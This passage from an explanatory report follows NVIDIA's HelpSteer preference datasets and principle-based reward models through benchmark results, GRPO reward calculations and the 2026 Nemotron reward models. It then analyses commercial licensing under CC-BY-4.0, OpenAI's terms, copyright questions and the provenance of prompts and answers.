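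The generative model scored 83.8% on PrincipleBench, lower than every scalar model. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models focus too much on correctness because developers train them mainly on mathematics, code and logic. This fits the generative model's lower scores for relevance (79.7% against 94.9% for the scalar model) and for avoiding repetition (82.1% against 100%). But it also scored lower on factual accuracy (84.0% against 89.4%), so too much focus on correctness can't be the only reason.

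### Training an assistant with principles

Wang and colleagues then used the generative reward model to train Qwen3-32B as an assistant. The assistant writes four answers to each prompt without seeing the principle attached to it, and the reward model scores each answer against that principle. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the four rewards much as REINFORCE did in NVIDIA's earlier training, but it subtracts the average of all four from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation.

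The logarithms in the reward let it distinguish between answers that all probably meet the principle. Suppose the reward model gives the four answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 for meeting it. If the reward were 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", all four would get a 1 and the assistant would learn nothing from them.

| Probability of "yes" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
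| GRPO value, probability as the reward | −1.57 | −0.07 | +0.52 | +1.12 |
| GRPO value, log formula as the reward | −1.27 | −0.41 | +0.20 | +1.48 |

When the reward is the probability, the largest update pushes the assistant away from the worst answer, whereas with the log formula it pushes the assistant towards the best one. If all four answers are poor, the assistant instead mainly learns from the log formula to avoid the worst. Wang and colleagues expect this to help training, but they tested the idea only in a simulation of the rewards. The idea also assumes that the difference between 0.97 and 0.99 is meaningful, when it could be noise.

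The results below are from September 2025. Arena Hard v2 has new, harder prompts, mostly on code and mathematics, and compares each answer with one from OpenAI's o3-mini. WildBench has 1,024 varied prompts from real users.

| Assistant | MT Bench | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench | Price per million output tokens (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 9.38 | 44.0 | 67.57 | 7.2 |
| + principles | 9.50 | 55.6 | 70.33 | 7.2 |
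| + Bradley–Terry | 9.45 | 47.5 | 67.38 | 7.2 |
| o3-mini | 9.26 | 50.0 | 71.64 | 440 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.49 | 57.4 | 64.24 | 200 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 8.93 | 54.2 | 65.45 | 1,500 |

The trained assistant roughly matched o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 at less than 5% of their price. The low price comes from Qwen3-32B's small size rather than the training method, since the model cost the same before training. The price comparison assumes that all the assistants write equally long answers. Training took 864 hours on an eight-GPU machine, excluding the time for the reward model.

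Training with principles raised the Arena Hard score by 11.6 points, compared with 3.5 for Bradley–Terry. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the principles, because only the reward model trained on them reasons before scoring. A generative reward model trained on preferences would have been a closer baseline.

None of the Arena Hard scores correct for style. The team left out the official style correction because it depends on which other models' results are stored on the computer. When they ran it themselves, DeepSeek R1 scored 50.1, compared with 58.0 on the public leaderboard. This discrepancy is a good reason to distrust small differences between corrected scores, but without the correction, longer or better-formatted answers could explain some of the gain, as with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct.

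### Fixed attributes, human principles and written rubrics

A list of criteria for judging an answer is often called a rubric. Fixed attributes, like those in HelpSteer2, make answers easy to compare because every answer is rated on the same scales, but they leave out anything the scales don't cover. Principles from human feedback record what reviewers noticed. But if no one mentions repetition, the data doesn't show whether the answer avoided it or the reviewers overlooked it. A language model can write a rubric for each prompt at little cost, but it may choose criteria that people don't care about.

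The evidence that flexible principles beat a fixed one is mixed. The scalar model was trained on many principles but tested only on accuracy. It scored two points higher on RM-Bench and half a point lower on JudgeBench than the model trained only on helpfulness.

Wang and colleagues also tested three generative reward models from other teams, each with a different source of criteria.

| Model | Source of its criteria | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
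|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 32B | Human feedback | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| RewardAnything, 8B | 200 criteria chosen by hand, with labels from language models | 83.1 | 62.6 | 73.5 |
| R3, 14B | Rubrics adapted from other datasets' annotation criteria | 84.9 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Rubrics that the model writes itself | 83.9 | 66.0 | 73.9 |

NVIDIA's model came first on all three tests, but the source of the criteria may not be the reason. The models differ in size, starting model and training data. PrincipleBench comes from the same annotation project as NVIDIA's training data. On JudgeBench, models that compare two answers also had to choose correctly with the answers shown in both orders, which lowered RewardAnything's score by many points. On RM-Bench, the gaps are only 1.3 to 3.1 points.

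The Alibaba team's 2026 experiment with HelpSteer3 feedback isolates the value of human reasons more clearly. Rewarding a model for matching those reasons modestly improved its verdicts, but the study didn't compare human reasons with a rubric written by a strong model.

Specialists can also write criteria. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning with verifiable or rubric-graded rewards is now a standard part of post-training. The paper reports training an NVIDIA model separately on five sets of tasks that experts made for the data company Surge AI. After training on the tool-use tasks, the share of office tasks in which the model never opened the inbox or Slack fell from 74.3% to 41.2%. HelpSteer's feedback covers chat answers, so it would be unlikely to teach a model to check those sources.

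### NVIDIA's reward models in 2026

NVIDIA kept the idea of stated principles but returned to comparing pairs and using five-point scales. *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026) describes a reward model that NVIDIA released in March and used to train Nemotron 3 Super. The model gives each of two answers a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, then ranks the pair from 1 (the first is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). These scales match the verdicts and preference strengths in HelpSteer3, which is again in the training data.

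NVIDIA says in its Nemotron 3 Super report that principles let the company guide the assistant's behaviour on subjects such as safety and its own identity. Nemotron 3 Nano's reward model did not use principles. NVIDIA also used the new reward model for longer, throughout the main reinforcement learning stage and in a final RLHF stage. For some tasks with complex instructions, NVIDIA calculated rewards from a rubric fixed in advance.

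In June 2026, NVIDIA released a much larger reward model, built on the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. Developers can supply their own principles; if they supply none, the model judges general helpfulness. In an example from NVIDIA (2026), a user asks about the weather in Los Angeles. One answer says the model has no access to current data, while the other describes typical temperatures. The supplied principle requires answers to acknowledge the lack of real-time data, which settles the kind of case that HelpSteer2's correctness scale left unclear.

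When given several principles, the Ultra reward model scores and ranks the answers on each one, then gives an overall judgement. RLHF uses only the overall score. NVIDIA repeatedly tested the assistant for weaknesses and chose new training data to address them. Because the reward model follows written principles, NVIDIA could change what the model rewarded without retraining it.

For Nemotron 3.5 Super, released in October 2026, NVIDIA replaced the overall score with the average of the criterion scores. It also compared each answer with one from Google's Gemma 4 31B rather than with the assistant's other answers, as *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* explains. An average makes the reward easier to trace, but it weights every criterion equally. If an answer gets 5 for tone, 5 for format and 1 for accuracy, its average is 3.7, while an overall judgement could give the factual error more weight.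 If two criteria overlapped, the average would also count the same quality twice.

HelpSteer3's contribution to the newest models is harder to establish. NVIDIA describes the preference data for the Ultra reward model as an updated version of an earlier mixture, and the data for Nemotron 3.5 Super as similar, with new preferences added. In August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) also listed HelpSteer3 among the datasets it had examined for demographic balance for the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. HelpSteer3 was probably still in use, but NVIDIA doesn't give its share of the mixture. It could have influenced Nemotron 3.5 Super both directly, through RLHF in the model's general reinforcement learning stage, and indirectly, because the model later learns from several specialised teachers, one of which NVIDIA trained mainly with RLHF.

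## Licensing for commercial use

NVIDIA releases the HelpSteer datasets under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence (CC-BY-4.0), which lets companies use them to build and sell models. But NVIDIA can only license rights it holds, and much of the text came from ChatGPT users and other developers' models. Wang and colleagues therefore kept ChatGPT's answers and GPT-4's judgements out of the data. This removed the clearest legal risk, although the rights to some of the prompts remain uncertain.

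### What CC-BY-4.0 permits and requires

Under CC-BY-4.0, anyone may copy, share and adapt the material for any purpose, including commercial use. People who share it, or an adapted version, must credit the creator, link to the licence and state whether they made changes. They may not add legal or technical restrictions to the original material or imply that NVIDIA endorses them. NVIDIA can't withdraw the licence from people who follow these rules.

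The licence has no share-alike condition, so a company could translate HelpSteer3, add its own ratings and release the result on different terms, as long as it credits the original. A company that only trains on the data in-house shares nothing, so it does not have to give credit. It is unsettled whether a trained model counts as an adapted version of its training data, but this makes little practical difference for CC-BY data, because the developer would at most have to add a line of credit.

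The licence comes without a warranty, so NVIDIA doesn't guarantee that the text is free of other people's rights. The licence also doesn't cover other people's privacy rights. Wang and colleagues told annotators to skip any HelpSteer2 sample with personal details such as a private individual's name, address or phone number.

### Four layers of rights

Suppose a ChatGPT user asks for a weekend plan for Lisbon, then writes, "Swap the second museum for something outdoors", and later shares the conversation. The table shows how NVIDIA would turn this conversation into training data and what could restrict the use of each part.

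| Part | Made by | Possible restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| The two user messages (the prompt) | The ChatGPT user | The user's copyright and privacy |
| ChatGPT's original plan | OpenAI's model | OpenAI's terms, so NVIDIA discards it |
| A replacement plan and two answers to the last message | NVIDIA's or other developers' models | The licences of those models |
| Ratings, preferences and feedback | Paid annotators | The annotators' agreements with the companies that hired them |
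| A reward model trained on the result | NVIDIA, often from another company's model | The licence of the starting model |

The human labels are the simplest layer to license. Wang and colleagues report that all HelpSteer3 annotators consented, through the two vendors, to their work being used to train models. A single score is almost certainly too slight for copyright, but a paragraph of feedback may qualify, so NVIDIA also needs the right to publish the feedback. Vendors' contracts normally transfer such rights, although the papers mention only consent to training.

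The vendors also took steps to stop annotators from using language models. This protected the quality of the labels and matters for licensing, because feedback copied from ChatGPT would have reintroduced OpenAI's terms to the dataset.

### Why the team avoided GPT-4's labels

Under OpenAI's terms of March 2023, customers could not "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI" (OpenAI (2023)). In the first HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues quote this clause, call training on GPT-4's output "potentially litigious" and question whether anyone can truly open-source data that GPT-4 has labelled. NVIDIA develops language models itself, so the clause concerned it directly. The team also distrusted GPT-4's judgement, and later found signs that GPT-4's labels skewed a benchmark.

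In the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues rated nine preference datasets on their suitability for commercial use. They gave the top mark to HH-RLHF, Open Assistant and their own three datasets, all labelled by people. They gave a lower mark to UltraFeedback, Nectar, Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, where language models supplied some or all of the labels.

OpenAI still bans using its models' output to build competitors, both in its *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals, effective from 1 January, and in its *Europe Terms of Use*. Anthropic also restricts this use. Wang and colleagues noted in 2024 that various providers had such bans, so replacing GPT-4 with another proprietary model would not necessarily have solved the problem.

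Business customers have had slightly more freedom. An undated version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* lets them use output to develop models that mainly classify or organise data, provided that they don't distribute or sell those models. NVIDIA's reward models arguably fit this description, since they sort answers by quality, but NVIDIA publishes them, so the exception wouldn't have helped. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* also bans competing models "except for a Permitted Exception".

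The word "develop" is broader than "train". NVIDIA used MT Bench scores given by GPT-4 Turbo to help choose which saved version of an assistant to keep. On a literal reading, that is using output to develop a model, even though no GPT-4 text entered the training data. Developers commonly test models this way, and NVIDIA may have had an agreement that allowed it. This issue affects the assistants, not the HelpSteer data.

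### Contract and copyright

OpenAI's ban is a contract term. The same terms give the user ownership of the output and assign them all of OpenAI's rights in it, "if any". A ChatGPT user can therefore own an answer and still have promised not to build a competing model with it.

Copyright can be enforced against anyone who copies a protected work without permission or a legal exception, but a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who has never had an OpenAI account and downloads ChatGPT answers from a public website has not agreed to OpenAI's terms.

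Most AI companies probably have accounts, and the wording matters for them. The 2023 clause covered "output from the Services", which could include answers other people received. The 2026 terms define "Output" as what "you" receive in response to your own input, so a ban on using "Output" may not cover other people's conversations. A court might reject such a narrow reading, and OpenAI can also suspend the account of a customer it believes has broken the terms.

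Copyright gives OpenAI little additional protection in the United States. In 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author, so an answer written entirely by a model probably has no copyright. That makes it less clear how far a company can use a contract to restrict what people do with the text. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, the social media company, against a firm that scraped and sold public posts, partly because the claims conflicted with copyright law. A developer accused of breaking OpenAI's terms could make a similar argument, although that case wasn't about AI output.

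Avoiding GPT-4's labels was therefore a precaution that may not have been legally necessary. It still made sense for a dataset aimed at companies, whose lawyers may reject data that carries even a modest risk of a lawsuit.

### Where the prompts and answers came from

| Release | Prompts | Earlier assistant replies | Answers that annotators judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | About half from Scale AI, the rest from templates | None | NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter model |
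| HelpSteer2 | Nearly all from ShareGPT, the rest NVIDIA's own | NVIDIA's 22-billion-parameter model | Mostly NVIDIA models, with some from Mixtral 8x7B and people |
| HelpSteer3 | ShareGPT for code and other languages, WildChat for the rest | The same models that wrote the answers | 17 models from six developers |

The first release has the simplest history because NVIDIA commissioned or generated everything in it. HelpSteer2 took more realistic prompts from ShareGPT, whose conversations included ChatGPT's replies. Wang and colleagues removed all of those replies and, in samples with more than one user message, replaced them with replies from a model built for the purpose.

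1. They fine-tuned a 22-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on 128,000 examples from HelpSteer, Open Assistant and other permissively licensed datasets.
2. They trained it on HH-RLHF conversations, showing it all the user's messages in advance. In one conversation about a ski resort, the user's third message begins "No, I'm a beginner", so the model could learn that the hidden reply before it should ask about experience.
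3. They used reinforcement learning to reward replies that fitted the rest of the conversation. The reward model learned from Open Assistant, where several replies to one message often lead to different conversations. The preferred reply was the one that had led to the messages that followed.
4. For each missing reply, the model wrote 16 candidates. The team ranked them by their fit with the whole conversation, by how likely they made the user's next message, and by general helpfulness and safety. The candidate with the best average rank filled the gap.

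Some of the rebuilt conversations still contain contradictions or poor replies. This does limited harm, because annotators judge only the final answer, and a real assistant also has to handle confusing conversations. For HelpSteer3, the team filled the gaps with the same models that wrote the answers. They inspected about a hundred of these conversations and found few unnatural ones.

The team was equally cautious with Daring Anteater, the conversations it used to fine-tune assistants in 2024. The team followed an existing method for generating dialogues but replaced the OpenAI models with Mixtral and an earlier NVIDIA assistant.

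All but two of the 17 models that generated HelpSteer3's answers had public licences that allowed commercial use. The exceptions were Codestral 22B and Mistral Large 2, both developed by Mistral. Wang and colleagues explain that a contract with Mistral allowed NVIDIA to release the answers under a commercially permissive licence. Most outside researchers would find such a deal hard to get.

"Commercially permissive" terms can still include conditions. Google's terms for Gemma and Gemma 2 allow commercial use, but they count a model as a derivative of Gemma if it is trained on Gemma's output to perform similarly. This rule probably doesn't cover a reward model that learns to score Gemma's answers, since it doesn't imitate Gemma, but it might cover an assistant fine-tuned to copy those answers.

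### Could ChatGPT users license their conversations?

Wang and colleagues list ShareGPT under CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up copyright, and WildChat under ODC-BY, an attribution licence for databases. Neither label fully settles who holds the rights to the individual messages.

The ShareGPT collection that the team cites came from the RyokoAI account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Users had chosen to make their conversations public, but publishing a text doesn't waive its copyright. Only the copyright owner can waive it, so the CC0 label is effective only if the users agreed to it or the messages had no copyright.

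WildChat's legal position is stronger because its creators offered free access to a chatbot in return for users' consent to collect and share their conversations. But its ODC-BY license covers rights in the database as a whole and not necessarily in each message.

Many prompts, such as a request to explain photosynthesis, are too short or ordinary to be protected by copyright. The risk is greater when a user pastes in a short story, a news article or an employer's code. If the user doesn't own that text, they can't license it, whatever license the dataset carries. HelpSteer3's prompts are much longer than HelpSteer2's, so they are more likely to contain such material. NVIDIA screened for personal information and unsafe content, but the papers don't mention a check for copyrighted text.

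Even if some prompts are protected by copyright, training on them may be lawful. In 2025, US district courts reached different conclusions about whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, in cases with quite different facts. Courts also disagree about whether the resulting models contain copies of the works. In November 2025, a court in Munich held that a language model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them, while the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy because it didn't store the images it was trained on. Publishing a dataset raises a separate issue because it reproduces the prompts word for word.

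### Do prompts alone escape OpenAI's terms?

OpenAI's ban covers ChatGPT's output but not users' own words, so removing ChatGPT's replies takes nearly all of the data outside the ban. OpenAI states that users keep their rights in what they type.

Some output may remain, however, because users often paste part of an earlier reply into their next message. The first half of "You said the yolk sets near 70 °C, so why is mine runny?" repeats ChatGPT's answer, and even "Swap the second museum" indicates that ChatGPT's plan had at least two museums. A court is unlikely to care about a passing reference like this, but a pasted page of ChatGPT's text would be harder to dismiss. Most HelpSteer2 samples have only one user message, so they could contain ChatGPT's text only if the user had copied it from another conversation.

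### Why the reward models carry Meta's licence

NVIDIA fine-tuned many of its HelpSteer reward models from Meta's Llama models, so Meta's licence applies to those reward models. No Llama model wrote the answers in the datasets, so whether Meta's licence applies depends on the starting model. For example, Meta's terms didn't apply when NVIDIA trained its own Nemotron-4 340B on HelpSteer2.

The Llama 3.1 and 3.3 licences allow most commercial use but set more conditions than CC-BY. Developers who distribute a model based on Llama must include a copy of the licence, display "Built with Llama" and put "Llama" at the start of the model's name, which is why NVIDIA's model is called Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. Companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the Llama version need separate permission.

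The naming rule also covers models improved with Llama's "outputs or results". This may explain why HelpSteer3 has no Llama answers, although Llama was among the most popular open model families when the work began in August 2024. The scores of a Llama-based reward model are arguably results too. If so, a company that used them to train an unrelated assistant would have to put "Llama" in the assistant's name before release. The company could avoid this by using HelpSteer to train its own reward model from a model not based on Llama.

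The same rule may affect the improved answers that NVIDIA later released from its HelpSteer3 feedback and editing system, because Llama-based models wrote them. The CC-BY terms for the human feedback don't remove Meta's conditions from those answers.

### Use by other developers

Permissive terms made HelpSteer2 easy to include in larger collections. Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference both combined data from it with data labelled by language models. In a presentation on HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues say that the top ten models on RewardBench all used the dataset as of 8 November 2024, and that people had downloaded it more than 300,000 times in four months.

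These figures show that HelpSteer2 was widely used but give little indication of how much it helped. For example, it makes up at most about an eighth of Skywork-Preference. Several leading models also shared training data, so the ten models do not reflect ten independent decisions to use HelpSteer2. Download counts can include repeated downloads by the same team.

HelpSteer's permissive terms also don't cover the whole of a collection that mixes its data with other sources. NVIDIA's team presumably gave Skywork-Preference a lower mark for commercial use because it contains GPT-4 judgements. A company could still get the HelpSteer2 portion directly from NVIDIA.

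NVIDIA also supports the data in its training software. It released code for HelpSteer2 in NeMo-Aligner, and its newer library, NeMo RL, includes a loader for DPO on the HelpSteer3 preferences. According to NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025), the loader uses only the direction of each preference, so "slightly better" and "much better" count the same. For a tie, it enters the first answer as both the preferred and the rejected one and logs a warning. The two terms in the DPO loss then cancel out, leaving a constant loss of 0.69, so the model learns nothing from the pair and the computing time is wasted. Developers who use this version would do better to remove ties before training.

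Researchers outside NVIDIA were still using the datasets in 2026, for example to test steering methods, training losses and generative reward models.

### NVIDIA's commercial interest

In the same presentation, Wang and colleagues describe HelpSteer2 as "enterprise-friendly". The HelpSteer2 paper says that open data could help organisations of all sizes train good reward models.

NVIDIA also stands to gain from this, because it earns most of its money from the processors that developers use to train and run AI models. Free data and software make it more attractive for a company to train its own assistant rather than pay for access to someone else's, and a company that does so will often buy or rent NVIDIA's hardware.

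The reward model accounts for only a small part of this demand. Wang and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2 in 64 hours, using a machine with eight NVIDIA H100 processors. Training an assistant with SteerLM 2.0 took the equivalent of 1,184 hours on such a machine, although much of that time was spent generating text inefficiently. Running a popular assistant can take far more computing time.

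NVIDIA also needed the data for its own models and would have paid for much of the annotation even if it had kept the results private. Publishing the data cost little extra and led outsiders to test it. Publication also helped competitors, since the CC-BY-4.0 license lets anyone train on HelpSteer with another company's chips.
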